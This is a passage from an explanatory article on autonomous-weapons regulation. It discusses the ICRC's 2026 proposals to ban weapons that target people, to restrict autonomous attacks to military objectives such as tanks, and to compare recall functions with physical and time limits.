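The 74% is the chance that six steps all succeed when each succeeds 95% of the time. Shrinking the search area helps more than adding recall, and doing both works best. A jammer takes away recall, which moves the weapon from the right-hand column to the left, but it doesn't reduce the benefit of a smaller area. The drawback of a smaller area is that the weapon will often find nothing, because the target tank has driven out of it.

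Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended combining limits on target, time, place and scale with supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) concentrates on the choice of target. It proposes to prohibit "in all circumstances" autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The prohibition would apply even if the weapon could be switched off. The wording about presence, proximity or contact closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans such mines.

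The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, the wounded or people trying to surrender. It also expects police forces and armed groups to get hold of these weapons. These concerns have little to do with faulty communication links. Recall could help with surrender if an operator sees the raised hands in time, but it does nothing when the weapon's owner does not want to stop the attack.

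For everything else, the ICRC would allow autonomous attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasts them with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers, which may be a lawful target only during that time. A weapon that may attack only tanks does not have to detect such changes in status. Under this limit, the Harpy could stay in service, subject to the other restrictions, but the quadcopter that hunts men in a town could not.

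An earlier version of the UN text, according to the ICRC, limited these weapons to military targets of this kind, but the 2026 draft omitted the restriction. Armies have reason to resist it because trucks, command posts in ordinary houses and soldiers on foot make up a large share of what they attack, and none of these would qualify for an autonomous strike. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, less than two weeks after the conference, calls for governments to revisit a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

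These limits, like a mine's timer, cannot adjust to later news such as a ceasefire. But a short time limit would leave fewer weapons still searching when the news came, whereas a recall order has to reach each of them.

Limits written in software are as hard for outsiders to verify as a recall function, but physical limits are somewhat easier. An inspector can measure a fuel tank or a battery and estimate how long the weapon can stay dangerous, without learning the frequency used to recall it.
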